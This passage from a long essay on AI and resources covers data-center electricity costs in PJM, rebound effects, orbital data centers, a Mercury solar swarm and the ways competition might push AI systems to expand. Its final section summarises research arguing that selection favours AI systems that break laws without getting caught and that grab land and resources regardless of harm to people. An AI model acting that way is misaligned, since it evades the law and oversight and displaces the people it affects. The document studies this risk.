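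Data centers account for nearly all the recent growth in expected demand. Before the December 2025 auction, PJM (2025) raised its forecast of peak demand by about 5,250 megawatts and attributed nearly 5,100 to data centers. They didn't cause all of the price increase, because PJM also changed how it credits power plants in the year of the big jump, which reduced the supply it counted.

Joseph Bowring, whose firm independently monitors the market, attributes $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction to data centers. He also attributes to them 46 percent of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). His estimates cover both existing data centers and ones that developers may never build. Phillips, in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data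 Centers Built Elsewhere*, cautions that the 38 percent figure was preliminary and that Bowring was also arguing for a separate auction for data centers. PJM adds that customers won't pay the full $16.4 billion, since some suppliers have their own plants or long-term contracts.

The effect on household bills is much smaller, because capacity payments were only about 16 percent of PJM's wholesale power costs in 2025. Those costs rose by $23.5 billion that year, and figures from Utility Dive imply that capacity accounted for about a third of the increase. More than half of the increase came from the electricity itself, whose price also depends on natural gas. Howland reported in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (2026) that data centers accounted for 9 percent of all wholesale costs in the first part of 2026.

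In Philadelphia, the utility PECO said a household using 700 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $8.91 more a month from December 2026, an increase of 5.36 percent. PhillyVoice's *Some PECO electric bills could increase on Dec. 1* (2026) reports that PECO blamed growing demand and the retirement of power plants, among other causes. Even if data centers had caused the whole increase, it would come to about $107 a year, which hurts a poor family but is much less severe than losing access to electricity.

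So far, high prices have mostly moved money from customers to the owners of existing power plants, although they should attract new ones. New plants and upgrades added only 525 megawatts in the July auction, which fell 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's reliability requirement. A New Jersey government report, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), explains that investors are wary because they don't know how many data centers will be built or how PJM will change its rules. Consumer advocates have asked federal regulators to postpone the next auction, scheduled for December 9 to 15, until PJM takes data centers out of its forecast. Phillips reports in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* that Bowring's firm warns the auction could add another $5 billion to $10 billion in costs.

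Across the United States, retail electricity prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew more, according to a 2025 study by Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle. A grid has large fixed costs, and new customers help to pay for them. The study's data end before PJM's high capacity prices reached household bills in June 2025, so the two findings don't conflict. New customers can lower bills where the grid has spare capacity, but they raise bills where suppliers can't keep up with demand. Land is the extreme case, because its supply doesn't grow when rents rise.

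### Keeping necessities affordable

In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from higher electricity prices caused by data centers. Bowring says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, so that their bids no longer set the price for households. That would probably help, though data centers and households would still compete for the same gas and turbines.

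Broad ownership would let people gain from the bidding that now hurts them. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest giving workers shares in companies. But they worry that people would sell whatever they owned, since AI systems might be more patient and could pay more, so they suggest that limits on sales may be necessary. Congress set a precedent in 1971, when it settled Alaska Native land claims by giving about 44 million acres to corporations owned by Native shareholders. The shareholders couldn't sell their stock for 20 years, and Congress later extended the ban unless shareholders voted to lift it.

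Governments could also take a share of land rent and divide it equally. Korinek and Stiglitz favor taxing things in fixed supply because the tax doesn't reduce the supply. If governments shared out all the rent from the world's cropland, a family of four would receive the rent on about 0.8 hectares. The landless family in the table would be about as secure as the family with its own plot, however much the solar companies bid for land. But politicians can cut the payments. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and in 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half to help with a budget shortfall.

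A guaranteed quantity of food or power is harder to erode than a fixed sum of money, because it stays the same whatever happens to prices. Korinek and Stiglitz propose permanent rights to use a certain amount of energy, or an income that rises with the prices of scarce resources. Such a guarantee protects people most directly against being outbid, and it could be modest, because a person needs little land and power to survive. But it works only while somebody can enforce it, and they assume throughout that AI systems would respect people's property rights. A share of land rent would probably be easiest to introduce while a hectare still rents for $400 and landowners have little to lose.

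## Whether efficiency reduces total resource use

Industry would outbid people for land and power more slowly if it kept finding ways to use less of both. Manufacturers often find ways to save material. An aluminum can weighed about 85 grams in 1959 and less than 13 by 2011. But total aluminum use won't fall if people buy nearly seven times as many cans.

Dematerialization means needing less material to make something useful. Economists call decoupling relative when resource use grows more slowly than the economy, and absolute when resource use falls while the economy grows. World energy use has kept rising, but more slowly than the economy, so the decoupling has been only relative. *Biodiversity policy beyond economic growth* explains that absolute decoupling requires output per unit of resources to grow faster than output. Resource use per dollar has to fall by more than 2.9 percent a year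 if the economy grows by 3 percent a year, and by more than half every year if the economy doubles every year.

Britain's steam engines had come to need much less coal, but the country was burning more than ever when the English economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question* (1865). He called the belief that using fuel economically reduces consumption "wholly a confusion of ideas". *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) applies this passage to data centers.

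### What happens when efficiency doubles

Suppose an AI company answers 100 million questions a day and uses one watt-hour per answer, or 100 megawatt-hours in total. Its engineers then halve the electricity per answer. If electricity is the company's only cost and competition forces it to pass on the saving, the price halves too. The effect on total electricity use depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

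| Price elasticity | Answers per day | Electricity per day | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 50 megawatt-hours | 0% |
| 0.5 | 141 million | 71 megawatt-hours | 41% |
| 1 | 200 million | 100 megawatt-hours | 100% |
| 1.5 | 283 million | 141 megawatt-hours | 183% |

The last column shows the rebound effect, and the last row shows an example of the Jevons paradox. In general, if efficiency improves by a factor of *k* and the elasticity is ε, total use is multiplied by *k*^(ε − 1).

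If electricity is instead only a fifth of the company's costs, halving the electricity used per answer lowers the price by just 10 percent, and total electricity use falls to 59 megawatt-hours even with an elasticity of 1.5. So a change that saves only energy rarely increases total electricity use. But better AI chips and software usually also reduce the number of chips needed for each answer, and chips are expensive, so the price can fall nearly as fast as the energy use.

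Steve Sorrell and colleagues concluded in 2009 that the direct rebound was probably below 30 percent for household heating, cooling and driving in rich countries. The total rebound is larger, because a family that saves money on gasoline may spend it on a flight, and cheaper energy helps industries grow. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies in 2021 and found that these wider effects might cancel more than half the expected savings. That still leaves a saving, though economy-wide estimates rely heavily on models.

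Rebound can also shrink as people get enough of something. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated in 2012 that the price elasticity of demand for lighting in Britain reached about 1.7 in the late nineteenth century, when most homes were dim, and then fell rapidly. Jevons wrote when cheap energy was new and people had many unmet uses for it, and AI may be at a similar stage now.

### What countries have used so far

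*A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling* (Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2020) screened more than 8,000 publications and kept 835 that compared economic output with resource use or emissions. Resource use or emissions often grew more slowly than the economy (relative decoupling), but rarely fell over the long term while the economy grew (absolute decoupling). Worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions grew 2.5 percent a year from 1960 to 2014 while the economy grew 3.5 percent, but from 2000 to 2014 both grew 2.8 percent a year. *World economies' progress in decoupling from CO2 emissions* (Freire-González, Padilla Rosa and Raymond, 2024) examined 164 countries and found that the link between income and emissions is weakening, but that emissions have fallen as income rose only in some rich countries.

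In their review, Haberl and colleagues found no sign of long-term decoupling between economic output and useful exergy, which is roughly the physical work that energy ends up doing, such as turning a shaft or heating a furnace. This finding matters especially for an economy of machines. Countries have mostly saved energy by wasting less of it between the fuel and the task, and those savings are limited by how much waste there is to cut.

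The best recent evidence of absolute decoupling concerns carbon dioxide. Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is green growth happening?*, examined 36 high-income countries from 2013 to 2019. They counted a country as decoupled only if its emissions, including those from making the goods it imported, kept falling while its economy grew every year. Eleven countries met this test, including Britain, France and Germany. Their emissions fell by an average of 1.6 percent a year. At the rates they achieved, these countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95 percent.

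Vogel and Hickel conclude that this isn't green growth, because the countries would need cuts of 30 percent a year by 2025 to stay within their share of the carbon budget for 1.5 °C. That standard is very demanding, since it divides a small remaining budget equally among everyone in the world. A country can fail it and still show that emissions can fall while output grows. The slow pace of improvement is more worrying for displacement. Britain cut its emissions per dollar by 5.3 percent a year, among the fastest rates of the eleven countries. If an automated economy doubled in size every year and cut its emissions per dollar at the British rate, its total emissions would still rise by 89 percent a year.

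Carbon is also easier to decouple from economic growth than materials or land, because solar panels can replace a coal plant without anyone using less electricity. Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues in *More from Less* (2019) that rich countries now use less of many materials too. In 2015, American steel use was more than 15 percent below its peak, aluminum use 32 percent and copper use 40 percent, although the economy had kept growing. He credits competition, which rewards companies for buying less metal, and technology that lets them do it.

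McAfee's figures include imported metal but leave out the metal inside imported goods such as cars and washing machines. This omission could matter a lot, because although the American trade deficit in goods is only about 4 percent of the economy, manufacturing itself is only about a tenth.

A material footprint corrects for this by adding up everything mined, farmed or logged anywhere in the world to make what a country's people buy. Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a country's footprint rises by about 6 percent with every 10 percent increase in its output. In several studies that Haberl and colleagues reviewed, footprints grew about as fast as the economy. But a ton of gravel adds as much to a footprint as a ton of copper, and sand, gravel and similar minerals make up about half of the world's total. So McAfee may be right about some American metals even though the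 country's total footprint didn't fall.

Global figures avoid this dispute because the world as a whole has no imports. Material extraction has risen from 30 to 106 billion tons a year since 1970 (DevelopmentAid, 2024), while the world economy has grown nearly fivefold, so material use per dollar has fallen by only about 0.6 percent a year. According to the International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*, extraction could rise by 60 percent between 2020 and 2060 without urgent action.

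Recycling hasn't kept up with material use either. Resource Media's *Global economy needs 'fundamental restructuring' to achieve circularity* reports that industry used 7.3 billion tons of recycled material in 2021, up from 7.1 billion in 2018, but that the recycled share of all materials fell from 7.2 to 6.9 percent. Total use grew by about 7 billion tons over those three years, roughly the amount the world recycles in a year.

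Technical progress on particular products hasn't been enough so far. *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) compares the speed of progress with the growth of demand. If rising incomes push demand up by *g* percent a year and efficiency improves by *k* percent a year, resource use changes by about

*g* − (1 − ε)*k* percent a year.

With *g* at 3, *k* at 5 and ε at 0.5, use still rises by half a percent a year. If ε is above 1, faster progress makes use rise more steeply. The numbers were inconsistent with dematerialization in all 57 cases the paper examined, including some from information technology.

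### Less energy per answer, more energy for AI

AI has become more efficient much faster than steel or cars. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) cites Google's report that the energy used by its median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, while developers were increasing the computation used to train their best models four- to fivefold each year. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers still rose by 50 percent in 2025.

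If everything those data centers did had become 33 times as efficient in that year, they would have needed to do about 50 times as much work to use 50 percent more electricity. More likely, the median prompt is a poor guide to the total, because it is a short text question and a lot of electricity goes to training, video, long chains of reasoning and programs that work for hours on one request. Companies could settle this by publishing their total energy use and how much of each kind of work they did.

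Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that efficiency alone won't reduce AI's environmental harm. They point out that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, shipped 3.7 million of them in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though each generation is more efficient. Schön and colleagues add that AI companies systematically put their savings into expanding markets and creating new demand.

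Rising totals alone don't prove a rebound. AI also became much more capable in those years and investors were eager to pay for it, so companies might have bought more chips even without efficiency gains. Measuring the rebound requires estimating how much AI people would have used at the old prices. Some uses, such as a free chatbot for hundreds of millions of people, would probably have been unaffordable, which makes a large rebound likely but doesn't establish its size.

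Luccioni and colleagues cite Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, who noted that forecasts of soaring electricity use during the dot-com boom never came true. Masanet, Koomey and others estimated in 2020 that data centers did about 550 percent more work in 2018 than in 2010 but used only 6 percent more electricity. Much of that saving came from moving work out of small, badly run server rooms into large, efficient data centers, which companies can do only once. Data centers' electricity use has climbed quickly since 2018.

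*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect resource use to keep rising. Earlier systems learned mostly from human writing, which is limited. Newer ones can improve by using more computation on each problem and by learning from their own attempts. The paper predicts that developers would use even a thousandfold gain in software efficiency for deeper reasoning and larger deployments. This is plausible, but buyers will pay for deeper reasoning only while the better answers are worth the extra money.

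AI could also save energy elsewhere. The IEA estimated in 2025 that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 percent in 2035, several times what it expected data centers to emit. Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated the same year that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions from power, food and road transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tons a year by 2035. Both estimates depend on widespread adoption, and the IEA saw no momentum that would guarantee it.

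Measured savings are smaller and harder to find. Luccioni and colleagues cite a study based on Google Maps data in which AI-assisted navigation reduced emissions by an average of 3.4 percent. Easier driving might also lead people to drive more. Oil companies also use AI to save money, and *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) warns that cheaper extraction can increase demand for oil and gas. A deal between Microsoft and ExxonMobil aimed to raise production by 50,000 barrels a day. Burning that much oil releases nearly 8 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, although some of the oil would replace oil from other wells.

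A large rebound harms the environment, but the people who cause it usually get something they wanted. Masley, in *Jevons' Paradox*, objects to treating rebound as purely negative. When lighting became cheap, British families burned more fuel and could read after dark.

### When machines are the customers

People can eat only so much food and drive only one car at a time. Once they have enough, further efficiency mostly saves resources. Machines that build more machines have no such limit, and efficiency lets them multiply faster.

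The earlier economy of steel mills and machine shops illustrates this. It starts with 150 machines, uses 400 tons of steel in the first year and grows by 57 percent a year. If engineers halve the steel in each new machine from 4 tons to 2, the economy can move 25 machines from mills to shops, leaving 75 in each. The mills then make 300 tons of steel, which the shops turn into 150 machines. Fifteen of these replace machines that wear out, and the other 135 expand the economy by 90 percent.

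| Year | Steel used, 4 tons per machine | Steel used, 2 tons per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 tons | 300 tons |
| 2 | 627 tons | 570 tons |
| 3 | 982 tons | 1,083 tons |
| 5 | 2,410 tons | 3,910 tons |
| 10 | 22,700 tons | 96,800 tons |

The more efficient economy uses less steel for two years, but by the tenth year it uses more than four times as much as the less efficient one. This happens because it turns everything it saves into more machines, so the increase doesn't depend on anyone responding to a lower price. If it ran out of ore or land, efficiency would determine how many machines it could support, but it would still use all the ore or land it could get.

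Greater efficiency fails to reduce total resource use only if nearly all output goes back into growth, whether because of competition or because an AI system has a goal it can never finish. If people owned the factories, they would presumably slow production once they had enough houses and robots, and lighter machines would then reduce the total amount of steel used.

### Whether value can outgrow energy

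The physicist Thomas Murphy argues in *Limits to economic growth* (2022) that if energy and material use stopped rising, the economy couldn't keep growing for long through things like music, medical advice and better software. Energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year and the energy needed per dollar has fallen by about 1 percent, which together give economic growth of about 3 percent. Neither trend can last, because energy growth would run into limits such as waste heat within a few centuries, and many devices are already close to their maximum efficiency. Electric motors turn 80 to 90 percent of their electricity into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light.

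Murphy then imagines that physical activity stops growing when it makes up half of the economy, and the rest keeps the total growing tenfold per century. After *t* years, the physical share is

0.5 × 10^(−*t*/100),

or 5 percent after one century and 0.5 percent after two. Food, energy and materials would then be almost free compared with people's incomes. Murphy finds this absurd, because everybody needs them and their supply is limited. One rich person could buy them all and raise the price. He concludes that their prices must stop falling relative to incomes, and that growth in everything else must then stop too.

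Many economists would reject that last step. Paul Romer compares growth to cooking, where gains come from better recipes and not just from more cooking. Nobody knows of a limit to how much people could value a better recipe. Necessities can also become a tiny share of spending without anyone cornering the market. Farming produced well over a third of American output in the mid-1800s and produces about 1 percent now. A buyer who tried to acquire all the wheat would drive up its price long before succeeding, and farmers would plant more.

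The economists' argument is stronger as long as people are the only customers. If everyone has enough to eat, a richer population doesn't need to bid up the price of wheat. But Murphy's assumption fits an economy in which machines also need land, because their demand could keep raising its price after people had enough to eat. His limit would eventually stop growth, but it gives people little protection, since industry could reach it by using up the farmland.

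### What absolute decoupling would look like

The most useful global figure is the UN's count of total extraction. Absolute decoupling would mean that extraction fell for several years while the world economy kept growing; a fall during a recession would be weak evidence of it. For extraction to fall while the economy grows by 3 percent a year, material use per dollar would have to drop about five times as fast as it has since 1970. Measuring decoupling would also require separate figures for copper, steel and land, since a fall in gravel use could hide a rise in all three.

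The IEA expects the total electricity used by data centers to double by 2030. If that total instead stayed flat or fell for several years while data centers did more work, it would be strong evidence against a large rebound from AI efficiency gains. The price of computing would help explain why electricity use had stopped growing. If computing kept getting cheaper, customers would probably be getting enough of it. If it became more expensive, a shortage of chips or grid connections would be the likelier explanation, and electricity use could start rising again as soon as the shortage ended.

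## Whether industry would move into space

A company that can't get a grid connection or a permit on the ground might put its data center in orbit. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites that would run AI, a system it calls Starmind. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio, approved the plan on November 25. SpaceX had asked to be exempt from deployment deadlines, but it must have one satellite working by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035 and all by 2040, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

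The first Starmind design carries 120 kilowatts of computing equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. A million of them would total 120 gigawatts, about the capacity of all the world's data centers in late 2026. But if SpaceX had only the 100,000 satellites required by its 2035 deadline, they would total 12 gigawatts, less than the 93 AI data centers that the IEA tracks already have.

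Other companies have smaller plans. Tom's Hardware reports that China launched a satellite called Supercomputing-1 in September. In October, Google launched a test satellite for its Project Suncatcher, with four AI chips and 1,000 watts of solar power. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) reports that the startup Starcloud has applied to launch up to 88,000 satellites and that Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, has applied to launch 51,600. It adds that the Chinese company Adaspace is pursuing a similar project.

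Even a million satellites would free only a little land on Earth. Solar farms with average American output could supply their 120 gigawatts from about 11,000 square kilometers, less than a thousandth of the world's cropland.

### Cooling and cost in orbit

Space is cold, but there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A flat radiator that loses heat from both faces gives off

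2*AεσT*⁴ watts,

where *A* is its area, *T* its temperature in kelvins, *σ* the same constant as in the Earth's heat balance, and *ε* a measure of how well its surface radiates, about 0.9 for a good coating. At 60 °C, each square meter gives off about 1,250 watts, so one megawatt takes about 800 square meters, or perhaps 900 allowing for heat arriving from the Earth below. The solar panels for that megawatt would cover about 3,700 square meters at 20 percent efficiency. Cooling is therefore possible, but the radiators add weight.

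*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes saving weight by putting the chips between the solar cells and the radiator in a single panel. A dark panel facing the Sun settles at close to 60 °C, and the chips would add no heat because they would run on sunlight the panel had already absorbed.

Cost is a more serious objection. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) assumes 40 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt. To match his benchmark of $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt on the ground, building and launching the satellite would have to cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Launch alone costs more than $3,000 per kilogram on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. He thinks orbit will suit processing data collected in space before it suits general computing for users on the ground.

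Elon Musk predicted in October 2025 that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). He assumed 100 kilowatts per ton, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which would raise Turyshev's allowance to between $1,000 and $4,000 per kilogram. But each Starmind satellite might weigh up to 7.5 tons, according to Pultarova's *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit* (2026). At that weight, a satellite with 120 kilowatts on board would have about 62 kilograms per kilowatt, six times Musk's figure, which would lower the allowance to between $160 and $640 per kilogram.

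### Soot, metal and crowded orbits

SpaceX might need up to 77,000 Starship launches to put up the constellation, or about 15,300 a year. The world made 324 orbital launches in 2025. Pultarova reports one researcher's estimate that each Starship launch has the warming effect of 76,000 tons of carbon dioxide, while Impakter's *Data centres in space* gives 5,490 tons of carbon dioxide actually emitted. The rocket's methane can't produce more than a few thousand tons, so the larger figure probably includes other effects, such as soot released at high altitude.

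Gas plants supplying 120 gigawatts all year would emit about 420 million tons of carbon dioxide. The launches would add about 84 million tons a year by the lower figure and nearly 1.2 billion by the higher one. Depending on which figure is right, orbital data centers could be much better or much worse for the climate than gas-powered ones. Solar power on the ground would probably be better for the climate than either.

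Rockets burn about two-thirds of their propellant above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Soot released that high can stay for years because no rain washes it out. *Space Sustainability* (2026) cites a 2013 estimate that launches were depleting ozone by less than 0.1 percent. In 2025, Laura Revell and colleagues modeled about 2,000 launches a year and found a global ozone loss of about 0.3 percent. Much of that loss came from chlorine in solid-fuel exhaust, which Starship doesn't emit, so scaling their result to the number of Starship launches would overstate the damage.

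Satellites also leave metal in the atmosphere when they burn up on re-entry. Daniel Murphy and colleagues sampled the stratosphere from aircraft and reported in 2023 that about a tenth of the larger sulfuric acid particles there contained metal from spacecraft. Much of the aluminum probably becomes alumina, which can speed up ozone loss. Pultarova writes that tens or even hundreds of tons of metal may re-enter each year, but that estimate is far too low for Starmind. Replacing a million 7.5-ton satellites every five years would bring down 1.5 million tons a year, roughly a hundred times the mass of incoming meteoroids.

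José Ferreira and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a 250-kilogram satellite leaves about 30 kilograms of alumina. At that ratio, Starmind would produce 180,000 tons a year. In 2025, Christopher Maloney and colleagues modeled the effect of 10,000 tons a year and found temperature changes of up to about 1.5 °C in parts of the upper atmosphere, but the effect of 18 times that amount is unknown.

Nearly 19,000 satellites, working and dead, orbit the Earth. If 1 percent of Starmind's planned million satellites failed and could no longer steer, they would add 10,000 dead satellites, nearly as many as there are in SpaceX's current Starlink network. Air resistance brings down dead satellites from 500 kilometers within several years, but from 1,000 kilometers it can take centuries. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for orbits below 600 kilometers and requires a final plan before the company goes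 higher, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). Samantha Lawler, an astronomer who worked on a study of collision risk, calls a million satellites "completely unsafe for collisions" in Mongabay's *Rush to put AI data centers in space poses poorly understood dangers* (2026).

Astronomers expect to lose much of their view. The American Astronomical Society warns in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) that the satellites would reflect sunlight and that their waste heat would brighten the background for infrared telescopes. However, *Quiet Skies Report* (2025) found no robust evidence that launches or re-entries had so far distorted major radio surveys of the universe.

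### Taking Mercury apart

SpaceX told the FCC that Starmind would be a first step toward a civilization that can use all the Sun's power. *Eternity in Six Hours* (Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, 2013) describes how machines could build the solar collectors for such a civilization from material mined on Mercury. They would start with one square kilometer of solar panels on the planet and use their power to mine it and launch the material into space. Other machines would turn that material into more collectors, whose power would speed up the mining. The result would be a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors orbiting the Sun.

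Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, that half of the material is usable, and that turning mined rock into a working collector takes five years. Sunlight at Mercury averages about 9,100 watts per square meter, so the first square kilometer of collectors delivers about 3 gigawatts, of which 300 megawatts lift material. Escaping Mercury's gravity takes about 9 million joules per kilogram, so the machines lift about 33 kilograms a second. A complete shell made from half of Mercury, at the planet's present distance from the Sun, would weigh about 4 kilograms per square meter. At that weight, the first square kilometer of collectors can supply material for about 130 more square kilometers each year.

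The growth rate λ then satisfies

λe^(5λ) = 130,

which makes λ about 0.98 a year and the doubling time about eight and a half months. The five-year wait is the main brake, because without it the swarm would double every two days. Growing from one square kilometer to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings, or 39 years. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that dismantling the planet would take 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. Their figure is lower partly because gravity weakens as the planet shrinks, and partly because mining ends five years before the last collectors start work.

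The last few years of the dismantling look much too fast. Removing the second half of Mercury in eight and a half months would take so much power that if only 1 percent of it became heat on the planet, the surface would reach about 3,000 K, well above the melting point of iron. Keeping the surface at 1,000 K with the same 1 percent loss would stretch the dismantling to more than a century. But a swarm one ten-thousandth of the full size would supply several hundred million times as much power as people use now, so the delay hardly weakens the hope that industry would leave the Earth undisturbed.

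The plan also assumes that machines can run mines and factories on Mercury without supplies from Earth, and nobody has built anything like that even here.

### Dimming and heating the Earth

Starmind itself would block less than one part in 100,000 of the Earth's sunlight, even if each satellite measured 1,000 square meters and all their shadows fell on the Earth at once.

A solar swarm could do much more, and the greater danger is heat. Suppose collectors inside the Earth's orbit catch some of the Sun's light and radiate the energy evenly in all directions as infrared. Balbi and Lingam's formula, without feedbacks, gives the following results.

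| Share of the Sun's output caught | Added infrared, watts per square meter | Warming if the Earth keeps all its sunlight | Warming if the Earth loses the same share of sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.34 | 0.1 K | 0.03 K |
| 1 percent | 3.4 | 1 K | 0.3 K |
| 10 percent | 34 | 10 K | 3 K |

The Earth warms even when the collectors shade it, because it reflects 30 percent of sunlight but absorbs nearly all the infrared. A swarm like this would make much of the planet dangerously hot long before it was complete.

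Collectors that shaded the Earth and sent their heat elsewhere would cool it. With feedbacks, losing 1 percent of sunlight would eventually cool the planet by about 2 K, a little more than it has warmed since preindustrial times. Farming could probably adapt if the change came slowly. Losing 3 percent would cool the planet by nearly 6 K, most of the way to an ice age. The cold would ruin farming well before the loss of light did, because 1 percent less light usually lowers greenhouse harvests by 0.5 to 1 percent, as Leo Marcelis and colleagues found in 2006.

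Solar collectors could avoid shading the Earth with little loss of power. Seen from the Earth, a collector at Mercury's distance that orbits in the same plane as the Earth would cross the Sun for at most about six and a half hours every 116 days, and it could turn edge-on while it crossed. Most collectors would orbit at an angle to that plane and cross much less often. A complete swarm would lose about one part in 74,000 of its power this way. That is about 30,000 times the share of sunlight that reaches the Earth, because collectors so close to the Sun would also have to let through light that misses the Earth. Collectors beyond the Earth's orbit would not shade it.

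The swarm's waste heat is harder to keep away from the Earth. A flat radiator works best edge-on to the Sun, and its operator can rotate it around the line to the Sun until it is edge-on to the Earth too. But the collectors also get hot, and they have to face the Sun. Operators would need to plan for this heat before the swarm caught about 1 percent of the Sun's output.

### What has to come from the Earth first

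Industry might crowd the Earth well before it could build anything like this. In Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's land by about 2100, and building collectors in space is then "the obvious next step". Their model leaves out farming, so it doesn't show what happens to people in the meantime. (Smith works at Blue Origin.)

Launching everything from Earth uses a lot of energy, though a satellite can return more than its launch used. Starship burns roughly 1,000 tons of methane to lift about 100 tons, or around 500 million joules per kilogram of payload. The table leaves out the energy needed to build the satellite.

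| Satellite design | Power per kilogram | Time to match the launch energy | Energy returned in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starmind at 7.5 tons | 16 watts | 1 year | 5 times the launch energy |
| Turyshev's assumption | 25 watts | 8 months | 8 times |
| Musk's assumption | 100 watts | 2 months | 32 times |

So energy wouldn't prevent companies from building in orbit, but the number of launches might. Under Musk's assumption, generating as much power as the world uses today would take about 190 million tons of satellites, or 2 million Starship launches. With 7.5-ton Starmind satellites, it would take 12 million launches. To keep moving its growth off the planet, an industry that doubled every year would have to make most of its equipment from material on the Moon, asteroids or Mercury instead of launching it from Earth.

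On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, the Mercury swarm would match today's world energy use about 11 years after the first square kilometer started operating, and would reach 6,000 terawatts after about 17. Binder's solar-powered economy, doubling every 1.4 years, could reach 6,000 terawatts on the ground in 12 years and would cover all the land by then. Even if both started on the same day, the farmland would be covered about five years before the swarm reached 6,000 terawatts, unless something else held industry back.

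The growth an operator would give up by waiting depends on how much has to be shipped from the Earth. The first square kilometer of collectors would weigh only about 4,000 tons. If a few thousand more tons of robots and machine tools could build the rest, leaving the farmland alone would barely delay the swarm, which would support Christiano's guess of a month or so. If the machines on Mercury needed chips and spare parts from a vast industry on the Earth, waiting could delay the swarm by years, and an impatient operator might take the farmland first.

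The strongest sign that space could relieve the Earth in time would be industry on the Moon or an asteroid that doubled its own equipment while making most of its own parts, the test suggested earlier for Binder's robots. More launches alone would be much weaker evidence, since rockets and satellites are still built on Earth. Another sign would be whether data centers on the ground stopped growing as orbital ones opened. If both kept growing, companies would be using space to supplement their industry on Earth.

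## Whether competition among AI systems forces expansion

If an AI-run company spares farmland by building its solar farms only in the desert, competitors that build on both will grow faster and can soon outbid it for chips, machine tools and land. The company gives up growth, and panels cover the fields anyway. Competition selects for expansion because, whatever goals most AI systems have, the ones that reinvest most and grow fastest end up with most of the resources. Restraint by some of them therefore does not protect people from displacement.

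If this is right, it undermines the hope that AI systems will spare people because they care about them a little. Slight concern might be enough for a system with no rivals, but a system with rivals could lose its position by acting on it.

### From colonists to software

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out the argument for colonists who spread from star to star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", ships that can start new colonies. Colonies differ in what they value, and the first seed to reach an unsettled star system gets it, because nobody can enforce property rights there. Let *G* be the number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver to the next place, *x* the distance between colonies, and *T* the time between the founding of one colony and the next. If *G* were above 1 at the frontier, some colonists could accept slower growth, leave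 earlier and pull ahead of the rest. The frontier therefore settles at the highest speed, *x*/*T*, for which *G* is at least 1. At that speed, only one seed per colony survives, on average, to start another colony.

Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Resources that can't support rapid growth would survive, which might save a mountain range, but flat, sunny farmland with roads and power lines would be consumed.

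The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He thought that play, art and perhaps even consciousness might disappear if beings that spent resources on them lost out to beings that only worked. He argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changed which traits gave an advantage. That would probably require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

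Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to AI systems. Natural selection needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Companies will customize AI systems for different jobs, copy the ones that work and drop the rest. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so Hendrycks expects it to do better, even if harming people is not one of its goals.

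He relies on the Price equation, which describes how a trait spreads without mentioning genes:

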